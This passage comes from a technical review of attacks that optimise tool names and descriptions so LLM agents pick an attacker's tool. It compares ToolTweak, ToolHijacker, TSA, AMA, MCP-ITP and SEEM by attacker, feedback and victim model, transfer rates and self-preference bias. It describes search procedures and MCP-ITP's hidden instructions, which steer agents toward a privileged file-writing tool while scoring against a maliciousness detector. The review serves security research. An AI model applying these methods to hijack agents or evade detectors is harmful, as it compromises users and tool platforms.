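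| Qwen3-8B, with TSA | 88.65% | 87.94% |

Qwen3-8B, which has roughly a ninth as many parameters as Llama, wrote descriptions that Llama chose more often than those it wrote itself. The two methods also differ in their starting texts, feedback and stopping rules, so this doesn't show that Qwen3-8B is the better writer for Llama. But any advantage Llama had from writing for itself was too small to make up for the other differences. Rerunning TSA with Llama as the writer would change only the attacker model, so it would be far more informative about self-attacks than either row.

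### AMA and MCP-ITP

*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called AMA that can change a tool's parameter schema as well as its name and description. The attacker takes sample queries and ordinary tools from public datasets. An LLM generates a batch of new tools, and the software measures how often an agent chooses each one over a fixed set of queries. The LLM then generates variations of the tools the agent chose most often.

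AMA ranks each new tool by its selection rate plus a bonus for improving on the tool it came from:

$$V = p + \lambda\,(p - p_{\text{parent}})$$

Here $p$ is the new tool's selection rate, $p_{\text{parent}}$ is its predecessor's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 1$, a tool that rose from 30% to 50% gets a value of 70, and one that rose from 60% to 62% gets 64. The search would rank the first tool higher, even though agents currently choose it less often, on the assumption that it will keep improving.

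The main text of the AMA paper names four victims: Gemma-3 27B, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-2.5 32B and GPT-4o-mini. It doesn't name the model that writes the tools or make clear which model's choices are used to score them. If each victim supplied its own feedback, the results are direct attacks, and if it also wrote the tools, they are self-attacks. If one model's choices guided all the searches, most of the results are transfers. Mo and colleagues report success rates between 81% and 95% when the attacker knows the agent's field and tools, but these figures aren't evidence for or against self-attacks unless we know which model filled each role.

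*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is clearer about its models but has a different goal. Its hidden-instruction attack puts the instruction in the description of a tool that the agent is never supposed to call. The instruction is meant to make the agent use another, legitimate tool with more powerful permissions, such as one that can write files. The success rate counts calls to the legitimate tool.

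In MCP-ITP, DeepSeek-V3 writes the tool descriptions, Qwen3-32B supplies the feedback on invented queries, and Qwen3-8B checks whether each description looks malicious. A description earns one point for a call to the intended tool and half a point for a call to the poisoned tool itself, and it loses points if Qwen3-8B flags it. The search runs for at most three rounds of five candidates each.

All three of these models are also used as victims. When DeepSeek-V3 is the victim, the same model wrote the attack, but the attack was tuned on another model, which is rare in this literature. When Qwen3-32B is the victim, the attack is direct, meaning it was tuned on the victim itself, and a different model wrote it.

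The same model can be more or less vulnerable depending on its settings. Qwen3 models can run with or without a reasoning step before they answer. MCP-ITP succeeded on Qwen3-32B in 28.8% of valid responses with reasoning off and 69.9% with it on. This difference is larger than many differences between models, even though the weights are identical. A self-attack should therefore use the same settings, as well as the same weights, for the feedback and victim models.

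### Who played which role

| Study and attack | Attacker model | Feedback model | Victim models | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneh and colleagues, ToolTweak's main test | Each of six models | Same as attacker | Same as attacker | Self-attack |
| Shi and colleagues, ToolHijacker without gradients | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | Eight, including Llama-3.3-70B | Self-attack on Llama-3.3-70B, transfer to seven |
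| Shi and colleagues, ToolHijacker with gradients | None after initialisation | Llama-3-8B | The same eight | Direct on Llama-3-8B, transfer to seven |
| Dai and colleagues, TSA | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-5 | Direct on Llama-3.3-70B, transfer to four |
| Mo and colleagues, AMA | Not named in the main text | Not named in the main text | Four | Unclear |
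| Li, Wang and colleagues, MCP-ITP | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Nine models in twelve settings | Direct on Qwen3-32B, back onto the writer for DeepSeek-V3, transfer to seven |
| A developer testing its own agent | Any | The agent's own model | The agent's own model | Direct, or a self-attack if the agent's model also writes |

Apart from ToolTweak, the only clear self-attack in the table is ToolHijacker's test on Llama-3.3-70B. TSA never uses its writer as a victim, but three of its five victims are from the writer's model family, Qwen. If models tend to favour text written by models in their own family, the attack could have done better on those three victims for that reason, and TSA's design can't detect this.

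### Access and test queries

The attacks assume very different amounts of knowledge about the real agent, and the queries used to test their descriptions vary in how new they are.

| Attack | What the attacker knows about the real agent | Queries for optimisation | Queries for the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolTweak | Rival definitions, usage statistics and sample queries | 100 per task | The same 100 |
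| ToolHijacker | The task and the platform's public rules | 5 invented per task | 100 others per task |
| TSA, on TSABench | Public tool definitions, including the original | 5 or 7 per tool | 3 others per tool |
| AMA | In one setting, the agent's field and tools; in the other, neither | A fixed set from public data | The main text doesn't say whether they are new |
| MCP-ITP | The tools on the legitimate server | Invented from a tool's definition | The benchmark's own |

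TSA's entry gives two numbers because Dai and colleagues say they set aside seven queries per tool for optimisation, but list five in their settings. GPT-4o wrote the optimisation and test queries together, ten for each tool. The three test queries are held out, but they probably resemble the others more than real users' questions would. An outsider who optimised on queries from a different source might do worse.

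Testing a description against new competing tools matters as much as testing it on new queries, because it can win just by contrasting well with the tools used in the optimisation. ToolHijacker tests this more strictly than MCP-ITP. It optimises descriptions against invented competitors, then tests them against a library of 199 tools in MetaTool or 9,650 in ToolBench. In MCP-ITP, the attacker can read the legitimate server's tools in advance, and the final test uses those same tools.

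A self-attack, which uses one model in all three roles, can also be scored on queries that were not used for optimisation, but ToolTweak scores on the optimisation queries. Comparing its self-attack scores with TSA's transfer scores would therefore mix the effect of changing the victim with the effect of using a stricter test.

### What the attacks cost

Dai and colleagues found that optimisation took an average of 273 seconds per task for TSA and 249 seconds for ToolHijacker. Both attacks do this once, before the description is published. The 24-second difference gives little reason to choose one over the other, and both times depend on the hardware and on how many calls run in parallel.

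Call counts are easier to compare across papers, although they vary with how soon a search succeeds. Shi and colleagues counted 12 calls for ToolHijacker on one task. Dai and colleagues measured 249 seconds, which seems long for 12 calls, so the search probably ran for more rounds on their tasks. TSA tests up to ten candidates per round for up to 300 rounds, or at most 3,000 tool choices, but it can stop after three rounds. ToolTweak always uses 1,000 agent calls per tool.

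The number of agent calls AMA needs depends heavily on its batch size. If it keeps $n$ tools and generates $n$ variations of each, a round requires measuring $n^2$ selection rates. With a batch size of five and 20 queries per selection rate, for example, each round after the first would take 500 agent calls.

The searches that use few queries do so partly by accepting noisy scores. A description that wins 80% of the time would still win five out of five trials, and so look perfect, about a third of the time. An attacker with a stand-in has little reason to limit queries this way, because an open model can run on the attacker's own machine and the real platform never sees the failed attempts. Running 100 queries per candidate would take more computing time but would not add to the risk of being noticed.

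### When the developer is the attacker

A company that tests its own agent can use the agent's real model for feedback instead of a stand-in, along with the real system prompt, retriever and tool library. If its privacy rules allow, it can also use past user queries.

The developer of a closed model can also run attacks that outsiders can't. Shi and colleagues needed an open stand-in for the gradient-based version of their attack because it requires access to the model's internals. The developer could compute the gradients on the victim itself. It could also record the probability of each tool call, which would show whether a description was making its tool more likely to be chosen, even before the agent's choice changed. An outsider who sees only the chosen tool would miss this.

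None of this requires the developer to use its own model to write the tool descriptions. Once the real agent supplies the feedback, the developer can try several attacker models against it, including its own, and keep the strongest result. A self-attack alone would leave out attacker models that may do better, as the Qwen3-8B result suggests. Running only a stand-in attack makes sense if the developer wants to know what an outsider could achieve, but otherwise it wastes the access to the real agent that makes in-house testing worthwhile.

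## What happens when a description is moved to another model

A description optimised on one model usually still works on another, but how well depends mostly on which model receives it. Four studies measured this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a description worked better on a new model than on the model that had supplied the feedback for optimising it. In another, the new model chose the tool less often than before the attack.

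### ToolTweak's descriptions on other agents

Sneh and colleagues took the best name and description from each self-attack and tested them, unchanged, on other models from the same set. DeepSeek chose the target tool about 60% of the time on average, whichever model had written the text. Gemini and Llama mostly chose it between 20% and 40% of the time, against a baseline of about 20%. A provider would therefore gain much more from almost any of these descriptions with a DeepSeek agent than with a Gemini agent.

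The paper attributes this to the victim's architecture. But the models also differ in size and training, and the test doesn't vary these three factors separately. It shows only that the choice of victim matters more than the choice of writer.

The model that wrote the description still made some difference. Descriptions from GPT-OSS, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek worked better across the other models than those from the older Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. For DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-OSS, the most effective description was the model's own. Where another model's description did better, the victim's own came close. Sneh and colleagues call this a "self-bias" effect.

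DeepSeek's descriptions reached 81.6% on DeepSeek itself in the main test, more than 20 points above its average across all writers. Writing for itself explains only part of that gap, because DeepSeek also writes descriptions that work well on other models, and the loop had kept whichever of ten versions scored highest on DeepSeek.

### An additive model of the results

A simple model helps to pull these causes apart. Put the sources of the descriptions in the rows of a table and the victims in the columns, and write each result as

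$$R_{ij} = m + a_i + v_j + s\,[i=j]$$

$R_{ij}$ is the success rate when a description from model $i$ is tested on victim $j$, and $m$ is the overall level. Attacker skill, $a_i$, is how far the success rate of model $i$'s descriptions is above average across all victims. Victim susceptibility, $v_j$, is how far the success rate against victim $j$ is above average across all descriptions. The bracket equals 1 when source and victim are the same model and 0 otherwise, so $s$ is the self-attack advantage.

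There are two tempting comparisons, and both get $s$ wrong. Comparing a model's description on itself with the same description on another victim gives

$$R_{ii} - R_{ij} = s + (v_i - v_j)$$

which mixes the advantage with a difference in susceptibility. Comparing it with another model's description on the same victim gives

$$R_{ii} - R_{ki} = s + (a_i - a_k)$$

which mixes the advantage with a difference in skill. DeepSeek's 20-point gap is a comparison of this second kind.

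In a complete square table, the differences cancel. Each model appears equally often as source and as victim, both on the diagonal and off it, so $s$ is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of all the others. The smallest experiment that can estimate it has two models and four cells:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(R_{11} - R_{12}) - (R_{21} - R_{22})\big]$$

If $s$ were zero, the most skilled attacker would have the best description for every victim. In ToolTweak, three different models each had the best description for itself. This requires either some kind of match between source and victim or luck, and the best-of-ten selection makes luck more likely here.

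Using a single $s$ for all models is a simplification, and so is adding percentages that can't go above 100. Both cause problems in the next set of results.

### ToolHijacker on eight victims

Shi and colleagues tested their attack on eight victim models in two tool libraries, with 700 queries per library. They optimised the gradient-free version on Llama-3.3-70B and the gradient-based version on Llama-3-8B.

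| Victim | Gradient-free, MetaTool | Gradient-free, ToolBench | Gradient-based, MetaTool | Gradient-based, ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.00% | 93.29% | 99.71% | 94.43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.14% | 77.88% | 100% | 96.00% |
| Llama-3-70B | 98.14% | 77.57% | 96.14% | 91.57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.71% | 89.00% | 99.14% | 96.29% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.43% | 79.57% | 79.00% | 70.00% |
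| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.43% | 92.00% | 92.86% | 88.00% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.00% | 78.57% | 91.57% | 89.86% |
| GPT-4o | 96.43% | 85.14% | 91.86% | 84.43% |

On ToolBench, the gradient-free attack succeeded 89.00% of the time on the model it was tuned on. It did better on Llama-2-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was used for feedback during tuning. The retriever returned the attacker's tool for 95.14% of these queries, so no attack success rate could exceed that. Llama-2-7B therefore chose the tool about 98% of the time when the retriever returned it.

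The average success rate on the other seven victims was 5.6 to 8.2 percentage points lower than on the stand-in, depending on the column. These figures compare different victims, so part of the drop may be only because the stand-ins were easier to attack.

The two Llama models used as stand-ins provide the four cells needed for a rough estimate of $s$, which is 5.4 points on ToolBench and 3.7 on MetaTool. The rows differ in method as well as in stand-in, so these estimates are valid only if neither method suits one of the two victims better for some other reason.

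### Changing the stand-in

The same paper gives a complete table of stand-ins and victims for the gradient-free attack. It covers one MetaTool task, finding images of space, with 100 queries per cell. Rows are stand-ins, columns are victims, and figures are percentages.

| Stand-in | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
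| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 99 |
| Llama-3-70B | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 86 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 87 | 100 |
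| GPT-4o | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |

The table's diagonal almost certainly shows direct attacks, of which only the Llama-3.3-70B cell is a self-attack. Llama-3.3-70B is the paper's default writer, and it probably wrote the descriptions for every row. In a separate table that varies the writer, descriptions written by Llama-2-7B had an average success rate of only 69%. The Llama-2-7B row here averages 95%, which would be odd if that model had been writing as well as choosing.

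The four Llama models make a convenient small example. For each one as victim, take the result with its own feedback and subtract the average of the results with feedback from the other three:

| Victim | Own feedback | Average of the other three | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 89.3% | +10.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 99.7% | −0.7 |

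The average difference is 2.5 points, and all of it comes from Llama-2-7B. Eleven of the 16 cells are at 100% and two more are at 99%. When every description works almost every time, the table can't show whether one source would be better than another on a harder task.

Across all eight models, the diagonal averages 98.3% and the other cells 96.6%, so the estimated advantage of matching feedback is 1.7 points. Each row seems to come from a single description. A hundred queries give a fairly precise score for that description, but another run of the search could produce a different one and change the scores across the whole row.

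Shi and colleagues conclude that more powerful stand-in models make the attack substantially better. The table only weakly supports this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest average, 99.5%, but Llama-3-70B has the lowest, slightly below the much smaller Llama-2-7B.

The gradient-based version depended more on the model used for tuning. Descriptions tuned on Llama-3-8B had an average success rate of 96.5% across the eight victims, while those tuned on Llama-2-7B averaged 81.4%. Descriptions did not always transfer well even within the Llama family. Those tuned on Llama-2-7B worked every time on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and 95% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, but only 34% of the time on Llama-3-70B.

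### Changing the writer

The separate table changes the writer but keeps Llama-3.3-70B as the feedback model, following the paper's default settings. Its diagonal shows what happens when a model is given a description it wrote using another model's feedback. The task is again the one about images of space.

| Model | Its descriptions on the seven others | Its description on itself | The others' descriptions on it |
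|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64.9% | 98% | 97.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.7% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.0% | 99% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 43% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 100% | 94.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.3% | 74% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 100% | 94.3% |

Claude 3 Haiku's description worked every time on the seven other models and 43% of the time on Haiku itself. GPT-3.5's description also worked less often on GPT-3.5 than the average description by another model did. Shi and colleagues attribute Haiku's result to better security, but descriptions by Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o worked on Haiku 99% and 98% of the time.

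Over the full table, $s$ is −3.5 points, so the average model was slightly worse at attacking itself. This average depends heavily on individual models. Removing Haiku changes it to +2.2, and removing Llama-2-7B instead changes it to −8.5. The weak descriptions Llama-2-7B wrote for four of the models account for almost all of the advantage of about five points that those models seem to have on themselves.

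Llama-2-7B's description worked far better on itself than on most other models, but this is not clear evidence of a self-attack advantage. The same description worked 95% of the time on Llama-3-8B, so it may just have suited two small models that are easy to attack.

Eight models in three roles give 512 possible combinations. These two tables cover 120 of them, and only one is a self-attack. That self-attack, by Llama-3.3-70B, scored 99%, and nearly every other combination with Llama-3.3-70B as the victim scored 99% or 100%.

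### TSA and its rivals on newer victims

Dai and colleagues test newer models and report fewer scores near 100%. In TSA, Qwen3-8B writes the descriptions and Llama-3.3-70B supplies the feedback, so none of the results is a self-attack. Dai and colleagues also produced the figures for the rival attacks, two of which are useful here because they use no feedback from any tool-choosing model. One wraps the original description in a tag that marks it as important, and the other, GAPMA, has GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of an advertisement.

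| Victim on TSABench, with ten tools | TSA | ToolHijacker | Importance tag | GAPMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, the stand-in | 88.65% | 75.17% | 48.22% | 43.26% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 90.78% | 42.55% | 30.49% | 44.68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.43% | 71.63% | 50.35% | 41.13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.18% | 71.63% | 29.08% | 24.82% |
| GPT-5 | 92.13% | 80.85% | 42.55% | 36.17% |

TSA scored 3.5 points higher on GPT-5 than on its own stand-in, Llama, but this difference is about one standard error, so the two scores are effectively equal. GPT-5 is also better at the underlying task. With no attack, it chose the correct tool for 91% of queries, against 82% for Llama. If an exact copy of the correct tool would have taken half of those choices, TSA scored about 47 points more than the copy would have on GPT-5 and 48 more on Llama.

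The lowest TSA scores came from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, which belong to the same family as the model that wrote the descriptions. On MetaTool, all three Qwen victims scored below Llama and GPT-5. If sharing a family with the writer model raised scores, the effect was too small to show in these results.

ToolHijacker's drop from 75.17% to 42.55% on Qwen2.5-Coder is the largest in the table. Dai and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, meaning the descriptions had become too specific to Llama. ToolHijacker's lowest score on MetaTool was also on Qwen2.5-Coder, 58.15% compared with 82.97% on Llama, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

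Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the importance tag also lost almost 18 points between Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder, and nobody had fitted it to Llama. Qwen2.5-Coder may respond less to text that pushes hard for a choice. ToolHijacker's descriptions also did better on GPT-5 than on Llama, and lost less than four points on each of the other two Qwen models.

The attacks without feedback, GAPMA and the importance tag, also serve as controls for TSA. Averaged over both benchmarks, TSA's success rate was 6.4 points lower on the four new victims than on Llama. GAPMA's was 5.1 points lower, and the importance tag's was 1.2 points higher. Subtracting each control's change from TSA's leaves TSA with an advantage of roughly one to eight points on Llama, its stand-in.

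With 20 tools instead of ten, TSA showed no loss even without correction. It scored 80.14% on Llama on both benchmarks and averaged 80.40% on the new victims, while ToolHijacker still lost about eight points.

Dai and colleagues, who had an obvious interest in their own method doing well, reran the rival attack GAPMA on four of its original tools, with ten queries for each. With GPT-4o as the victim, the original paper had reported success rates of 0%, 0%, 100% and 0%. The rerun gave 90%, 0%, 60% and 100%. GAPMA did better overall in the rerun, but differences this large make single comparisons between attacks unreliable.

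### SEEM's edits mostly stay with one model

The biggest losses come from an attack that uses software rather than a model to edit a tool's existing text. In *SEEM*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) change words and then individual letters, keeping the changes that make the feedback model more likely to choose the tool. They report the share of questions in a science question set for which a model uses the target tool.

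| Text tuned on | Used by Vicuna-7B | Used by Llama-8B | Used by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original text) | 5.2% | 34.9% | 37.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.3% | 63.9% | 31.8% |
| Llama-8B | 57.3% | 95.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.9% | 54.2% | 46.0% |

Each victim used the tool most often when the software had tuned the text on that victim. The three direct attacks average 80.2% and the six transfers 43.8%, so $s$ is 36.4 points, about twenty times the estimate from ToolHijacker's table of stand-ins. Because this attack has no writer, the gap can only be an advantage of matching feedback. Some of the gap comes from the test, because the researchers calculated these shares on the queries available during the attack.

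As a control, Chen and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite the target tool's description. Use of the tool rose by about two points on both Vicuna and Llama and fell by five on GPT-3.5, which supports the idea that fitting the description to a model caused most of the effect. ToolTweak's first rewrite increased use far more, but its attacker model had instructions to make the tool attractive.

Chen and colleagues conclude that text tuned on larger models transfers more easily to smaller ones than the other way round. The evidence for this is thin because GPT-3.5 is the only larger model in the test. Even text tuned with GPT-3.5's own feedback gained only nine points on that model, so text tuned on a smaller model had little room to gain.

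Llama-8B and Vicuna were better stand-ins for each other than the larger GPT-3.5 was for either. Descriptions tuned on Llama-8B took Vicuna to 57.3%, while those tuned on GPT-3.5 took it to only 21.9%.

### Changing the retriever

A system with a large tool library may also use a different retriever from the one the description was optimised for. Shi and colleagues tested their descriptions with four retrievers on the task about images of space. All four returned the attacker's tool for every query, including the three they had not used in the gradient-based optimisation.

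SEEM's edits transferred much less reliably. Chen and colleagues measured how often a retriever placed the target tool in its top five results. OpenAI's Ada model did so for 82.3% of queries with the original description, but for only 48.8% after SEEM had tuned the description on BM25, an older method that ranks texts by matching words. In the other direction, tuning on Ada raised BM25's rate from 57.0% to 91.8%, nearly as high as the 93.7% from tuning on BM25 itself.

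A provider that tunes its tool description on the wrong retriever can therefore end up worse off than if it had kept the original. A transfer test that puts the tool directly on the LLM's shortlist would miss this.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement appears even when the victim model is unchanged. On MetaTool, ToolHijacker succeeded against Llama-3.3-70B in 99.71% of cases in Shi and colleagues' tests and 82.97% in Dai and colleagues' tests. The writer, feedback model and victim were the same each time. But Shi and colleagues told the agent to choose exactly one tool, while Dai and colleagues let it answer without one, and the competing tools also differed. The gap of almost 17 points is larger than most transfer losses in either paper.

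The studies also differ in which roles they vary. ToolTweak changes the writer and the feedback model together. One of ToolHijacker's tables changes only the feedback model, and the other only the writer. SEEM has no writer to change. The estimates of $s$, from −3.5 to +36.4 points, therefore don't measure the same kind of match. Only ToolTweak's design fits the definition of a self-attack advantage, but the ranges it reports are too broad to calculate one.

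The two searches also differ in how much they fit a description to the model that guides them. ToolHijacker's sentence-rewriting search can stop after its first round, so a new stand-in model may do little more than determine which of two early drafts from the same writing model is used. In SEEM's search, the feedback model determines every edit, which would explain why changing that model mattered so much more.

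Then there is the choice of yardstick. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025) divides the victim's selection rate by the source model's:

$$T_{i \to j} = \frac{\rho_j(D_i)}{\rho_i(D_i)}$$

$D_i$ is the set of descriptions tuned on model $i$, and $\rho_j$ is the rate at which model $j$ chooses the malicious tool. Suppose one model chooses it 80% of the time and another 40%, whichever model the description was tuned on. The ratio is then 2 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, even though the two sets of descriptions are equally good. The ratio can also make a failure look like a partial success. Moving SEEM's text from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 gives a ratio of 0.32, although GPT-3.5 used the tool less often than with the original text.

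By this measure, *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* finds that descriptions tuned on a model it calls LLaMA-3.5 transfer better to GPT-5.3 than descriptions tuned on GPT-5.3 transfer to LLaMA-3.5. That seems to contradict SEEM's claim about larger and smaller models, but a difference in how susceptible the two models are could produce either result. The name LLaMA-3.5 doesn't match any well-known Meta release, so the finding needs checking before anyone builds on it.

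### Models missing from the transfer tests

The newest victims in the four main studies are GPT-5 and Qwen3.8-27B, both in the TSA tests. None of the four studies tests transfer to an OpenAI model newer than GPT-5, a Claude model newer than Claude 4 Sonnet, a Gemini model newer than 2.5 Flash Lite or a Grok model newer than Grok 3 Mini. Claude 4 Sonnet was a victim only in the small rerun of GAPMA, where GPT-4o's descriptions of four tools succeeded on it between 50% and 100% of the time. The studies therefore don't test these companies' current flagship models, either as victims or as sources of descriptions. TSA's writer and stand-in are older open models, so its result on GPT-5 doesn't show how well GPT-5 would attack itself.

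Testing finished descriptions on other models takes fewer agent calls than producing them through self-attacks. With ToolTweak's 50 tools and 100 queries per task, self-attacks on five models would take 250,000 agent calls. Testing each model's finished descriptions on the other four would add 5,000 calls for each of the 20 pairings, or 100,000 in all.

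## Why a model may be its own most effective attacker

In ToolTweak's transfer test, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-OSS each chose the target tool most often when they had written its description themselves. One possible reason is that the optimisation loop kept the wording the victim had chosen most often. If so, any competent attacker with the same feedback would have done as well. Another possible reason is self-preference, meaning that the victim favours text in its own style, which would give its own descriptions an advantage before the loop had produced any feedback.

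What an attacker needs depends on the cause. If it is feedback fitting, the attacker has to see the agent's choices but can use any good model to write the tool descriptions. An attacker relying on self-preference would need to write them with the agent's own model, but might need little feedback.

Sneh and colleagues lean towards self-preference as the explanation, and suggest that the effect may extend an earlier finding about models that judge their own summaries. Their test can't confirm this, because it changed the writer and the feedback model at the same time.

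The timing of the gains doesn't rule out feedback fitting as the cause of DeepSeek's lead either. Most of its improvement came from its first rewrite, but later rounds added up to 20 points, which is close to its whole lead over the average writer when DeepSeek is the victim.

### Models judging their own summaries

The finding that Sneh and colleagues cite comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one of its own and one by a person or another model. In one test it picked the summary it judged better, and in another the one it thought it had written. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order strongly affected the models' choices. Swapping the order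 reversed Llama 2's choice in 89% of pairs and GPT-4's in 25%.

GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 couldn't tell its own from those of either GPT model. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly when a human had written the alternative.

Panickssery and colleagues didn't control for quality, so a model could have favoured its own summaries because they were better. They argue against this indirectly. If two models agreed on which summaries were better, and one preferred its own 60% of the time, the other would prefer its own 40% of the time, and the two figures would add up to 100%. The observed figures added up to more than 100%, so on at least some articles each model preferred its own summary. This comparison cancels differences in skill, as the four-cell formula for $s$ does.

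The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. Panickssery and colleagues treat this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, but not as proof. In another test, they swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own label. The swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

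### Familiar wording

A model could also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that models favour text they find predictable, which usually includes their own. They measure this with perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}_M(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_M(x_i \mid c,\, x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a text of $n$ tokens, $c$ is whatever comes before it, and $p_M$ is the probability model $M$ gives each token in turn. The same text can have low perplexity for one model and high perplexity for another.

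The data came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models to the same question. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. The difference, 0.52, was the largest among eight models. For three of them, it was negative.

Most of the models for which Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity rated predictable answers higher than people did. At a given perplexity, most of them treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same. If tool choice works this way, an outside attacker could do as well as the victim by writing text that is equally predictable to the victim. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, so they didn't test the explanation on it.

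Later results suggest that predictability is only part of the cause. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. For these outputs, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested a judge on pairs of answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so perplexity accounts for at most 16% of the variation in preference.

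For tool descriptions, we lack a measurement of whether a victim model's own text is more predictable to it than another model's. Sneh and colleagues calculated perplexity with GPT-2, which was not one of their victims. The descriptions that DeepSeek and Llama wrote were slightly more predictable to GPT-2 than the originals, though the scores overlapped almost completely. Researchers could directly compare Llama's perplexity on its own descriptions and on DeepSeek's, because Llama's weights are public.

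### Separating bias from quality

Tasks with checkable answers show when a model's preference for its own answer is justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of the same seven other models. They looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. On maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, Qwen still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because Qwen's answer was rarely the wrong one in these pairs.

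The 86% may have nothing to do with style, because a model that makes a mistake when solving a problem can repeat it when checking the solution. Tool descriptions contain no worked answer for the model to agree with, so this source of self-preference should be largely absent.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' votes for their own answers with a baseline built from models of similar ability. The comparison removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on the same set of maths problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, seven of 11 models still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

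In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style as a factor by having models judge selections instead of prose. Self-preference was no longer significant after they controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. But telling a judge that it had produced something changed the score even when the content stayed the same. A tool-selection test should therefore never reveal who wrote a description.

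### Choosing products, papers and films

The studies closest to tool choice ask a model to choose an item rather than grade a text. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between two versions of an item, for example by recommending one of two products to a client. Models chose the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The human figure is rough because only six people judged each type of item.

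This is a preference for text by language models in general, which doesn't imply that each model prefers its own text to other models' text. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-4 chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose them 89% of the time and Mixtral-8x22B 95%. GPT-4 still chose them 87% of the time when it had written the descriptions without being told to make them attractive to buyers.

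*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the 2025 data to separate the two. It used an additive model in which $s$ is the own-model advantage, the same model as for ToolTweak's transfer results.

| Items | Own-model advantage, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Products | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Paper abstracts | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Films | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |
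| All three | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |

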